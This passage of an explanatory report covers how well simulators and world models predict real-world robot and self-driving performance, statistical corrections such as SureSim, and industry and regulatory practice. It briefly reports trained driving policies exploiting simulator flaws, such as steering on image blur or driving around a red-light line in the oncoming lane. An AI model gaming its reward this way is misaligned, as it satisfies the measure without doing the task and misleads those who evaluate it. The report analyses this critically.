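Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also takes into account how much a wrong order would cost. For each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, we take the difference between their real scores. Each policy then gets the largest such difference that involves it, and MMRV is the average over all policies:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j\,\in\,W_i}|R_i-R_j|$$

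$W_i$ is the set of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to policy $i$. If $W_i$ is empty, policy $i$ contributes 0. Here A contributes 0, and B and C contribute 0.05 each, so MMRV is 0.033, where lower is better.

The Pearson correlation is high mainly because A is far ahead of the others in both tests. An engineer who wants the best policy would correctly choose A. But if A were too slow to use, the engineer would choose C over B and lose five points of real success.

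The simulated scores are also 13 points too low on average, which none of the three measures reflects. Simulated scores of 8%, 6% and 5.5% would give perfect results on all three. Someone who needs to know how often a robot will succeed, not just which policy is better, also has to compare the simulated and real success rates directly.

### Physics simulators checked against real robots

SIMPLER (2024) was an influential early test of whether simulators could rank general-purpose robot policies. *Sim-as-eval* (2026), a set of reading notes on this research, describes how SIMPLER's developers copied two real robot setups. They fitted the simulated arm's controller to recorded movements, then pasted the simulated arm and objects over photographs of the real workspace. They tested six policies, including one model at three stages of training, with 24 to 75 real trials per task and about 1,500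 simulated trials in total. For one robot, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.924 across tasks, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) averaged 0.056.

The developers also tried averaging each policy's score over many varied versions of the scene. Although varied scenes help a policy learn, this predicted real performance less well than matching the simulation to the real scene. The correlation was 0.778 and the MMRV was 0.143.

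Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *MolmoSpaces*. They built a benchmark from a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested policies as released, with no extra training in the simulator. For picking up objects, simulated and real scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. (Without ties, a Spearman correlation of 0.98 requires at least eight policies.) The real scores came from 752 tasks in RoboArena, where evaluators in different places test policies on the same type of robot arm. The correlations for opening and closing drawers and doors were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

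Changing the verb in an instruction can change how far one policy outperforms another in simulation. Kim and colleagues found that π0.5 beat its predecessor π0 by 14 percentage points with some wordings of the picking task, but by less than a point with wordings that were common in the policies' real training data.

Soft objects are harder to simulate, but Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) also obtained high correlations in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*. Gaussian splatting represents a scanned scene as many small colored blobs, which a program can render from any viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues scanned their workspace with a phone and adjusted the colors to match the robot's cameras. They modeled each object as a network of masses and springs. For soft objects, they fitted the springs' stiffness to video of a person handling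 the object. They then tested four types of policy, each saved at several points in training, for roughly 12 to 16 versions per task.

| Task | Real trials per version | Full simulator | Without color matching | Without fitted physics | IsaacLab, a standard simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a plush toy | 20 | 0.944 | 0.805 | 0.694 | not tested |
| Routing a rope | 27 | 0.901 | 0.714 | 0.832 | 0.237 |
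| Pushing a T-shaped block | 16 | 0.915 | 0.529 | 0.905 | 0.649 |

The numbers are Pearson correlations. For the block, wrong colors did far more harm than wrong friction. Wei and colleagues found almost the opposite when they used simulated data to train policies for a similar task. The difference is plausible because Zhang and colleagues trained their policies only on real images, which didn't include the simulator's colors, while Wei and colleagues trained theirs on both real and simulated images.

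The rope results also show a weakness of MMRV. IsaacLab had a better MMRV than the simulator without color matching (0.270 against 0.343), although its Pearson correlation was much lower. Zhang and colleagues explain that almost every policy did badly in IsaacLab, which left fewer pairs of policies it could misrank.

Simulated averages can be accurate even when many individual trials are wrong. Zhang and colleagues replayed in simulation the commands from 300 real attempts to pack the toy. The replay succeeded 143 times and the real robot 131 times, a difference of four percentage points. But the outcomes differed in 62 attempts. Only the replay succeeded in 37 of these and only the real robot in the other 25, so most of the errors cancelled out. The simulator is therefore more useful for comparing average success rates than for predicting whether a single attempt will work.

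Developers can also use such a simulator to decide when to stop training. For one policy that packed the toy, success in both simulation and reality peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000.

### Tests inside world models

A world model can also replace the physics engine in a test. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started each simulated trial from the first camera images of a real RoboArena trial. The policy then acted for 30 seconds inside the world model, and GPT-4o scored its progress from 0 to 5. Running 4,186 simulated trials across eight policies took about 100 hours on one graphics processor. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of eight gives a Spearman correlation of 0.976, so the simulated order was almost exactly right.

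When Jeon and colleagues scored each trial only as a success or failure, rather than by progress, the Spearman correlation fell to 0.922. A world model sometimes makes an object vanish from the gripper, and a progress score can still give the policy credit for what it did before that. They caution that tasks with long periods of contact remain difficult because the model has to keep the objects consistent throughout.

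Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like a spacecraft, a mine, an operating room and other places where tests are difficult. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, so the researchers suggest that the method could check policies before they are used in such places. This doesn't follow, because the real trials took place in ordinary surroundings. The result shows that changing the scenery barely affected the simulated ranking, but it doesn't show whether a real spacecraft would affect the real ranking.

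Tests in world models have another source of error. World models don't store object positions that can be checked, so a second model usually has to judge from the images whether the robot succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written robot programs, cites a benchmark of 13 such judges, the best of which had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would give 0.5.

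Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures. A policy that succeeds in 80% of trials would then score $0.8\times0.77+0.2\times0.23\approx66\%$, and one that succeeds in 40% would score about 45%. The order would still be correct, and the correlation could be perfect with enough trials, but the judge's errors would shrink a 40-point difference to about 22 points. If those errors favored one policy's style of movement, the order could change too.

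The world models that Wang and colleagues trained on ropes, mugs and piles of small pieces also ranked policies fairly well. The team tested four types of policy at several stages of training, from the same 20 starting positions per task in the world model and on the real robot. Simulated and real scores rose together on all four tasks, although the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of them. All the starting positions resembled the world model's training data, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar situations.

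Google's Gemini Robotics team has tested its policies inside Veo, the company's video generator. *Sim-as-eval* reports that the team checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials, far more than most academic studies can run. According to Wang and colleagues, the tests cover safety and unfamiliar situations as well as ordinary performance. Other researchers can't easily repeat them, because systems like this are often closed.

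### Simulators that disagree

Each study above checks one main simulator, usually one that its authors built. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* instead compares three existing simulators, using the same five policies and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers changed the scenes in four ways and ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The best policy depended on the simulator:

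| What changed | Best on the real robot | Best in VLA-Arena | Best in SIMPLER | Best in REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
| Positions of objects | π0.5 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
| Wording of instructions | π0.5 | π0.5 | π0.5 | π0.5 |
| New objects | π0.5 | π0.5 | not tested | π0.5 |

The average Spearman correlation with the real ranking was 0.700 for REALM, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.400 for SIMPLER. The correlations varied widely with the type of change tested. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the wording changed, but its correlation was zero when the lighting and image quality changed. Although REALM had the best average, an engineer choosing a policy for changes in lighting would have picked the right one with SIMPLER but not with REALM.

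Noise in the real tests may explain some of the mismatch between simulated and real results. Nine tasks with five trials each give about 45 real trials per policy for each kind of change. If two policies have true success rates of 45% and 55%, a test of that size would rank them in the wrong order about one time in six. The simulated scores come from about four times as many trials, so noise is less likely to explain why results differed between simulators.

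The researchers blame inaccurate simulators rather than differences between the simulated and real tasks. To check this, they replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hot dog. The policies ranked in the same order each time, although their success rates changed. This supports the researchers' explanation, but the check covered only one task in one simulator.

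On the real robot, new objects harmed the policies' performance most, followed by new positions, new wording and new lighting. Only REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, new positions did by far the most harm, so a developer who relied on it might focus on the wrong weakness.

SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation in this comparison was 0.402, far below the 0.924 that its developers had found with other policies and tasks. *Sim-as-eval* reports an even larger mismatch found by the team behind AutoEval, a system that runs real robot tests automatically. A policy called Open-π0 failed all 50 attempts in a SIMPLER-style simulation of a kitchen sink but succeeded in 47 of 50 on the real robot. The simulator hadn't been checked on that family of policies before. A published correlation therefore applies to a simulator only with the policies and tasks in the study, and an engineer with a new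 type of policy needs a few real trials to check whether it still holds.

### Why correlations can look too good

One reason is that most studies compare few policies. If we treat the policies as a random sample, a Pearson correlation of 0.92 from six policies is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.99. With eight policies and a correlation of 0.99, as in RoboWorld, the range is much narrower, from about 0.94 to just under 1. Testing versions of one policy saved at different stages of training adds less evidence than testing the same number of unrelated policies, because the versions are probably sensitive to the same simulator errors.

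A wide spread in quality also raises the correlation. Suppose the simulator misjudges each policy by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of $s$ points. The correlation is then about

$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+8^2}}$$

This gives 0.95 for a mixture of weak and strong policies with $s=25$, but only 0.53 for a group of similar policies with $s=5$, even though the simulator is the same. The simulator will almost never put two policies in the wrong order if they differ by 40 points, but it will do so about a third of the time if they differ by 5.

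Studies often include half-trained policies, while a developer usually wants to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last. SIMPLER's six policies ranged from weak to strong, and the studies by Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both included policies from early in training. Their correlations between simulated and real performance are good evidence that simulation can identify a bad policy, but weaker evidence that it can show which of two good policies is better.

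Researchers can also tune a simulator to the real results it should predict, as Kadian and colleagues did with Habitat. In *A Practical Recipe*, training the policies briefly in REALM before testing them raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. But *Sim-as-eval* notes that ten simulated demonstrations per task helped while 20 did harm. A team that uses the real results to choose the best amount will probably report too high a correlation. The training also changes the policy, so the simulated test no longer evaluates the production model.

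Developers can also tune their policies to a test. Li and colleagues report that the RoboDojo leaderboard guards against this by accepting an entry only after an official test that includes a consistency check on layouts the developers haven't seen. The equivalent safeguard for a simulator is to fix all its settings and then check it on policies that weren't used to choose them.

Small real tests have the opposite effect and make correlations look too low. A policy with a true success rate of 50% will typically score about 11 points too high or too low in 20 real trials. With that much noise and a spread of 25 points between policies, even a perfect simulator would reach a correlation of only about 0.91. Zhang and colleagues' correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 may therefore be close to the highest their tests could have shown. Results from real tests don't match each other perfectly either; AutoEval's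 automatic tests on real robots had a correlation of 0.942 with tests that people ran.

### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, which estimates a policy's real-world score from many simulated trials and a few real ones. It applies prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method for combining many easily obtained predictions with a small number of accurate measurements.

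The engineer draws a large number of scenes at random, for example different objects in different positions, and runs the policy on all of them in simulation. The engineer then sets up $n$ of these scenes on the real robot as well. For scene $i$, let $Y_i$ be the real score and $f_i$ the simulated score. With $N$ additional scenes that only the simulator runs, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

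The left-hand average is the simulated score, and the right-hand average is the correction, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier. Suppose the policy averages 0.46 on the simulated scenes. On the paired scenes, it averages 0.60 in reality and 0.50 in simulation. The correction is $0.60-0.50=0.10$, so the estimate is $0.46+0.10=0.56$.

The estimate is lower than the real average of 0.60 because the paired scenes seem to have been slightly easy. The policy scored 0.50 on the simulated copies of those scenes but only 0.46 on the other simulated scenes.

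The method works even if the simulator is inaccurate. On average, the simulated scores in the two parts of the formula cancel out, which leaves the policy's true real-world score. If the simulator adds 20 points to every score, for example, the correction removes them. An inaccurate simulator makes the estimate less precise, but not systematically too high or too low.

### When the correction helps

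Let $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ be the variances of a policy's real and simulated scores across scenes, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores. This correlation is measured across scenes for one policy, whereas the ones above are measured across policies using their average scores. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still predict poorly which scenes a given policy will fail on.

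With a very large number of simulated trials, the left-hand average has almost no random error, and the variance of the estimate comes from the paired differences:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)\approx\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}$$

If the engineer ignored the simulator and averaged the real scores, the variance would be $\sigma_Y^2/n$. The simulator therefore helps only if $\sigma_f^2<2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f$, or

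$$\rho>\frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}$$

When real and simulated scores have equal variance, subtracting the simulated score from each real score reduces the variance only if their correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of zero, the subtraction doubles the variance because it only adds noise.

A tuned weight removes this problem. Instead of applying the full correction, the engineer can multiply the simulator's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

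$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

$\bar Y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the average real and simulated scores on the paired scenes, and $\bar f_N$ is the average on the additional ones. A weight of 1 gives the plain estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. In the example, a weight of 0.5 would give $0.60+0.5\times(0.46-0.50)=0.58$. Statisticians call this a control variate. With many simulated trials, the variance is

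$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu_\lambda)\approx\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2-2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight, $\lambda^*=\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$. Substituting it back gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu_{\lambda^*})\approx\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_Y^2}{n}$$

The tuned estimate's variance is never larger than that of the real average alone, and any nonzero correlation makes it smaller. If real and simulated scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.3, the plain estimate has 1.4 times the variance of the real average, while the tuned one has 0.91 times. At a correlation of 0.9, these figures fall to 0.20 and 0.19.

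### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real Franka arm. They collected about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy was trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on the other objects. The other was π0, further trained to put seven objects into a box. Each analysis used 60 paired trials and up to 700 or about 2,100 additional simulated trials, and the team repeated it with 100 random selections of the real results.

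The scene-by-scene correlation for the tomato policy was about 0.7 (the paper gives both 0.72 and 0.70). For π0 it was 0.59 across all four starting positions of the objects, and about −0.05 without the hardest one. The last two columns below use the paper's variances to show how much the simulator could help in each case. They give the variance of the corrected estimate as a multiple of the variance of the real average, assuming unlimited simulated trials. The tuned column is calculated from the formula above, because the team didn't use a tuned weight in these tests.

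| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired differences | Plain estimate | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 2.07 | 1.00 |

SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% for the tomato policy and by more than 20% for π0 with four positions. With three positions, there was no reduction. A tuned weight would have made almost no difference in the two successful tests. It would have helped mainly in the third, by excluding the simulator's results.

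The third test failed even though the average scores were similar, at 0.983 for the real policy and 0.932 for its simulated copy. The real policy almost always succeeded, so there was hardly any variation for the simulator to predict. The same policy and simulator gave a useful correction once the scenes included a position that was sometimes too hard for the policy.

To raise the correlation, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and reality, and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions. Averaging also makes the simulated scores vary less, which lowers the correlation the plain estimate needs to break even. In the four-position test, the published variances imply a break-even point of about 0.3 rather than 0.5.

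They also adjusted the simulated lighting to maximize the policy's success in simulation. In an ordinary test, this could make the simulated score misleading. Here the paired trials correct any resulting bias, as long as the lighting stays fixed afterward.

### What limits the savings

Judging by the variances, the simulator could have saved nearly half of the real trials for the tomato policy, but it actually saved closer to a quarter. The saving was smaller largely because Badithela and colleagues used 90% confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials and any pattern of scores, which makes them wider than ordinary approximate intervals. For the tomato policy, the interval was 0.187 wide with real trials alone and 0.16 wide with the simulator added.

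An existing control-variate method gives narrower intervals in some cases but without the same guarantee. It estimates the variance from the few paired trials, and if that estimate is too low, the interval will be too narrow. Badithela and colleagues checked this by treating one simulator as the real world, so they could calculate the true score. As they added more simulated trials, the control-variate intervals contained the true score less often.

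Simulated trials can replace real ones only up to a point. For π0 with four positions, SureSim's interval stopped shrinking after about 500 additional simulated trials, when nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired differences. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many real trials, however many simulated ones the engineer ran.

Engineers can also get more information from each real trial. *Sim-as-eval* cites research in which scoring a policy's progress, instead of only success or failure, cut by up to half the number of trials needed to tell two policies apart. AutoEval used automation to run about 850 real trials a day with roughly three human interventions.

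SureSim's guarantee depends on drawing the paired and additional scenes in the same way, which is difficult in practice. Badithela and colleagues didn't have thousands of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the additional objects from a digital library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. In the four-position test, π0 averaged 0.820 on simulated copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects. If the library objects are simply harder, the method will underestimate π0's success on the real objects by nearly five points. The paired trials can't correct this, because they include none of the library objects. An engineer testing a robot for a particular warehouse can avoid this by listing the objects the robot will handle, simulating all of them, and choosing the real trials at random from the same list.

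## How do self-driving companies use simulation for testing and for training?

A few hundred trials can show how often a robot arm drops a tomato, but car crashes are too rare to measure this way. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. A self-driving car would need to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it crashes less often, and the next software update could make that result out of date. Companies therefore test new versions in simulation, and several now train their software there too.

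### From recordings to traffic that reacts

The simplest way to simulate traffic is log replay. A company records a real drive, then has new software drive a simulated car through the same scene while every other road user repeats what they did in the recording. This way, the company doesn't have to write rules for how people drive.

In a replay of recorded traffic, the other drivers don't react to the simulated car. Suppose a recorded driver follows 10 metres behind at 15 metres per second. If the new software slows the car to 10 metres per second, the recorded driver hits it two seconds later, whereas a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also hide a fault in the software. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, that driver will slow down in every replay, even if the new software signals too late for anyone to notice. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis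 in American cities, considers replay insufficient because the traffic doesn't react (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

Replay is still an easy way to find weak spots. *World Engine* (2026), a study that used Huawei's driving system as well as public data, ran a driving model against replayed traffic and flagged scenes where the model hit something or left the road. This produced 5,340 difficult scenes for further training.

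In closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to the car. Their behavior often comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules that makes each simulated driver speed up or slow down to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Such rules can cause errors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple examined all 187 collisions their driving policy had in 44,097 short scenarios based on Waymo's recordings. They blamed 104 on rule-based drivers, some of whom swerved straight into the car, and 78 on scenarios that began with the car already touching something. They judged only the remaining five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers were assessing their own policy, but a scenario that begins with a collision is clearly the simulator's error.

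Newer simulators learn road users' behavior from recordings. The one in *World Engine* generates paths for all the surrounding traffic at once, and engineers can guide it towards particular events, such as another car cutting in. They can turn one recorded scene into hundreds of variations. Its developers acknowledge that it is less realistic for pedestrians and cyclists, who are the road users most vulnerable in a crash.

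### Creating what the sensors would see

Once a simulated car leaves the recorded path, the simulator also needs new camera images. *World Engine* rebuilds each scene with Gaussian splatting, the method Zhang and colleagues used for their robot workspace. The images are good near the recorded path but get worse further away, so the simulator is least reliable when the car drives very differently from the original driver.

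A world model can generate the missing views. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. The simulator produces camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Engineers can change the car's route, move other vehicles, or describe new weather in words. For example, they can ask whether the car could have safely kept going in a situation where it gave way.

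Waymo has also used the model to simulate a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road. Waymo has little or no real driving to compare these scenes with, so it can't check whether the elephant behaves like a real one. Generated tests have this problem in general, because companies most need to simulate the rarest events and have the least real data to check those simulations against.

### What the companies publish about their tests

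Waymo reported billions of simulated miles in February 2026 and tens of billions in August, though it's unclear whether the August figure is weekly or a total. Its cars had driven just over 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver. Simulated mileage is weak evidence of safety, because a car never meets the situations its simulator leaves out, however many miles it drives there.

Companies also recreate dangerous moments from real drives. One Waymo simulation begins with a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then switches to generated sensor data as the Waymo car evades it. Tesla replays past failures to see whether a new model handles them better, according to a summary of a company talk posted by Sawyer Merritt. The summary says a neural network simulates all eight of the car's cameras, and engineers can insert a pedestrian or a car cutting in. This account is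 second-hand, so it deserves less weight than a company document.

Passing a recreated crash is good evidence only if the simulator is realistic. "Realism" can refer to quite different measurements:

| System | Realism figure | What it measures | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waabi World | 99.7% | Whether the same software drives the same way in matched real and simulated situations | Waabi |
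| Waymo World Model | None published | Not stated | Waymo, with internal benchmarks |
| Apple's self-play policy | 0.62 | How closely simulated road users behave like recorded ones | Its developers, using a public Waymo benchmark |

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops driverless trucks and taxis, makes the most specific claim about how closely its simulation matches the real world. According to its website, it builds a digital copy of a real situation, runs the same software in both, and measures the difference between the vehicle's two paths. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Tech Brew (2025) that a match across many situations would prove there is no difference between simulation and the real world. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) gives Waabi's score as 99.7% and notes that other companies don't share similar measurements.

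Waabi's method is sound because it measures what the vehicle does, not how good the images look. But the score doesn't support as strong a conclusion as Urtasun's. A paired test can include only situations that a real vehicle has been in, so it can't check how simulated drivers would respond if the software did something new. The average may also hide the cases that matter most. As a hypothetical example, the remaining 0.3% could mean that the vehicle behaved differently in three of every 1,000 20-second clips. At 50 km/h, 829,000 km of driving is about three million clips, so there would be roughly 9,000 mismatches for every crash by a human driver. Even a few of them could greatly change the crash rate.

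Waabi and Waymo disagree about whether simulation can replace real driving. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi considers its simulator accurate enough to prove its trucks safe without driving them for miles on real roads. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can substitute for driving without a human. Each position suits the company's interests, since Waymo has more real miles. But Waymo's position is easier to defend, because only real driving can reveal a kind of event that nobody thought to simulate.

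### Which systems on the road learn in simulation

Waymo trains its driving software partly in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an "inner learning loop" in which the software, called the Driver, is trained by reinforcement learning in the company's simulator. Another network, the Critic, evaluates its driving. The Driver also learns from real drives. When the Critic flags poor driving there, Waymo generates a better alternative and uses it as training data. Waymo doesn't say how much of the training is simulated, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the simulated part adds.

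The driving model in openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the American company comma.ai, is trained entirely in a simulator. Other companies have published less about the software their customers use. Waabi says it uses its simulator to test and train its driving software. PlusAI (2026) trains its truck software in simulations where the same policy controls several vehicles that interact, and a separate safety layer checks each planned path for collisions. According to Merritt's summary, Tesla uses its simulator for training, but that doesn't establish that any particular release was trained in it.

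*World Engine* shows how simulated training could improve Huawei's driving system, which is in more than a million vehicles. The researchers trained a model on 80,000 hours of real driving, then trained it further on a mix of five million ordinary clips and one million simulated clips based on scenes that were difficult for the model. In a production test simulator, collisions with cars cutting in fell by 45.5% across 643 rare cases, and collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% across 10,986 ordinary cases.

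The road test was much less informative. The new model drove about 200 km in Shanghai without human intervention, while the old one needed one intervention. Having no interventions in 200 km is consistent with a true rate as high as one every 67 km. The test car was in development mode, so the study doesn't show that customers' cars use the new model.

### How comma.ai trains a driver inside a world model

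comma.ai set out its method in a 2025 paper, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, and describes the version that it shipped in 2026 in the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*. The training has three stages:

1. One network learns to compress the images from two forward cameras to a twelfth of their original size.
2. A world model with two billion parameters learns from 2.5 million minutes of recorded driving. Given the last two seconds and the car's next movement, it predicts the next compressed image.
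3. A much smaller driving policy drives inside the world model for up to seven seconds at a time. The simulation adds delays and errors to its steering, gas and brakes, and the policy learns to copy the actions that the world model recommends.

The world model can recommend good actions because it also receives one second of images from later in the recording. These images indicate where the car should end up, even after an error has pushed it off course. The policy doesn't get those images, so it has to learn to recover using what its cameras show. Pomerleau used drawn roads for the same purpose.

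comma.ai had already shipped driving models trained in simulation since 2021. The older simulator shifted recorded images to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. It could represent only small changes in speed, and the resulting models didn't reliably settle at a sensible speed on highways. According to comma.ai, the new model does this better. People using early versions of the software now prefer to let the model control the car's speed, instead of using openpilot's ordinary cruise control. This evidence comes from real roads, but it measures what drivers like, not how often the system makes a dangerous mistake.

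The company also found that policies trained in hand-coded simulators learned to exploit flaws in the images. For example, if the picture blurs in a particular way whenever the car is too far left, a policy can learn to steer right when it detects the blur, without learning anything about lanes. comma.ai expects this problem to disappear as long as the policy is smaller than the world model, which seems too optimistic. A small policy may be unable to exploit a complicated flaw, but the flaw that let Habitat's agents slide along walls was very simple. Training a policy to copy recommended actions may protect against this better than keeping it small, because the policy isn't trained to maximize a reward.

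### Learning to drive without human examples

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy without any recorded driving. They built a simulator called Gigaflow, which contains eight road maps with 136 km of lanes and represents vehicles as simple boxes. The policy learns through self-play, which means interacting with copies of itself. A single policy controls up to 150 road users at once, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user has a destination and its own mix of rewards for getting there, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying signals. As a result, the policy has to cope with road users that range from cautious drivers to ones that run red lights.

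One training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. At the paper's price of under $5 per million km, the computing cost less than $8,000. The resulting policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. Two of the benchmarks use scenes recorded on real roads, including imperfect detections of other road users. But the scenes last only 8 to 14 seconds, and the simulator still controls much of the traffic.

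In Gigaflow, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. This can't be meaningfully compared with the human figure of 829,000 km per crash, because every other vehicle was a copy of the policy set to prioritize safety, and all of them received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any sensors on a real car could supply such information. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their work took place entirely in simulation and doesn't show that the policy would work in the physical world.

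A policy trained by driving among copies of itself (self-play) may also have more trouble sharing a road with real drivers than with those copies. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies the difference between self-play policies and human behavior as one of the main obstacles to using such policies. For instance, two copies might learn that the faster car goes first at a narrow gap, which would be dangerous with a human driver who expects the other car to stop.

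A team at the University of Tartu is trying to use this approach on a real car. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), they trained policies on a detailed map of their city, then tested them in CARLA, a separate simulator that Gigaflow's developers had also used. On one set of routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow's scored 93. The Tartu policies had far less experience (57 and 630 simulated years, against about 9,500), and CARLA's maps were new to them. They made no real progress in CARLA until the team randomly varied how strongly the simulated cars responded to steering and acceleration.

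Testing in the second simulator, CARLA, also revealed a loophole in the training penalty for running red lights. The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the policy lost points for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane, which CARLA counted as running the light. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this loophole. Most of the others came from a difference in the rules rather than dangerous driving, because CARLA penalizes a car that is still entering the junction when the light changes.

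### What regulators require

In the European Union, a manufacturer that uses simulated miles as evidence that a driverless vehicle is safe must also show that its simulator is credible. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving such vehicles, covers the credibility of "virtual toolchains", the simulators and related software used in testing. The manufacturer has to document what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, and what expertise its users need. It also has to document whether the simulator suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, because a simulator that is credible for motorway driving may not be credible for a city center.

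The regulation is still in force. The Commission amended it in March 2026, mainly by adding an annex on automated valet parking (Applus+ IDIADA, *IRIS Highlights*, 2026). Manufacturers can now seek approval to sell unlimited numbers of cars with this feature. Under the earlier scheme, they could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, present structured evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after release. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. Simulated tests are therefore part of the evidence, alongside reports of what happens on the road.

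These rules were not yet binding in early December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft regulation, which the UN received on July 28, so the rules can't take effect before late January 2027, although Autonomous Vehicle International reported that they would take effect in about a month. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation (FIA) calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

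### Why companies trusted simulated tests first

When a simulated test ends in a crash, an engineer can watch it and decide whether the simulator was at fault, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did for 187 crashes. Training produces too many crashes for anyone to watch, and the policy learns from the unrealistic ones too. Companies could also train on recordings of human drivers, which contain no simulator errors, and Waymo says it used to rely heavily on them.

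Researchers never followed this order strictly, as Pomerleau's van shows. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) describes a policy that learned to steer from simulated examples and then drove on public roads in the United Kingdom. It averaged 3 km between interventions while following a lane, which was impressive for a research project but far from good enough for a product.

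The order no longer holds among companies, since comma.ai and Waymo both use simulation to train driving software that the public uses. It still holds in regulation. The European credibility assessment applies to simulators used for validation, and the UN criteria apply to test environments. A simulator used only for training seems to need no such assessment, presumably because regulators judge the finished vehicle. This is reasonable as long as the tests don't share the training simulator's errors.

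### When one simulator does both jobs

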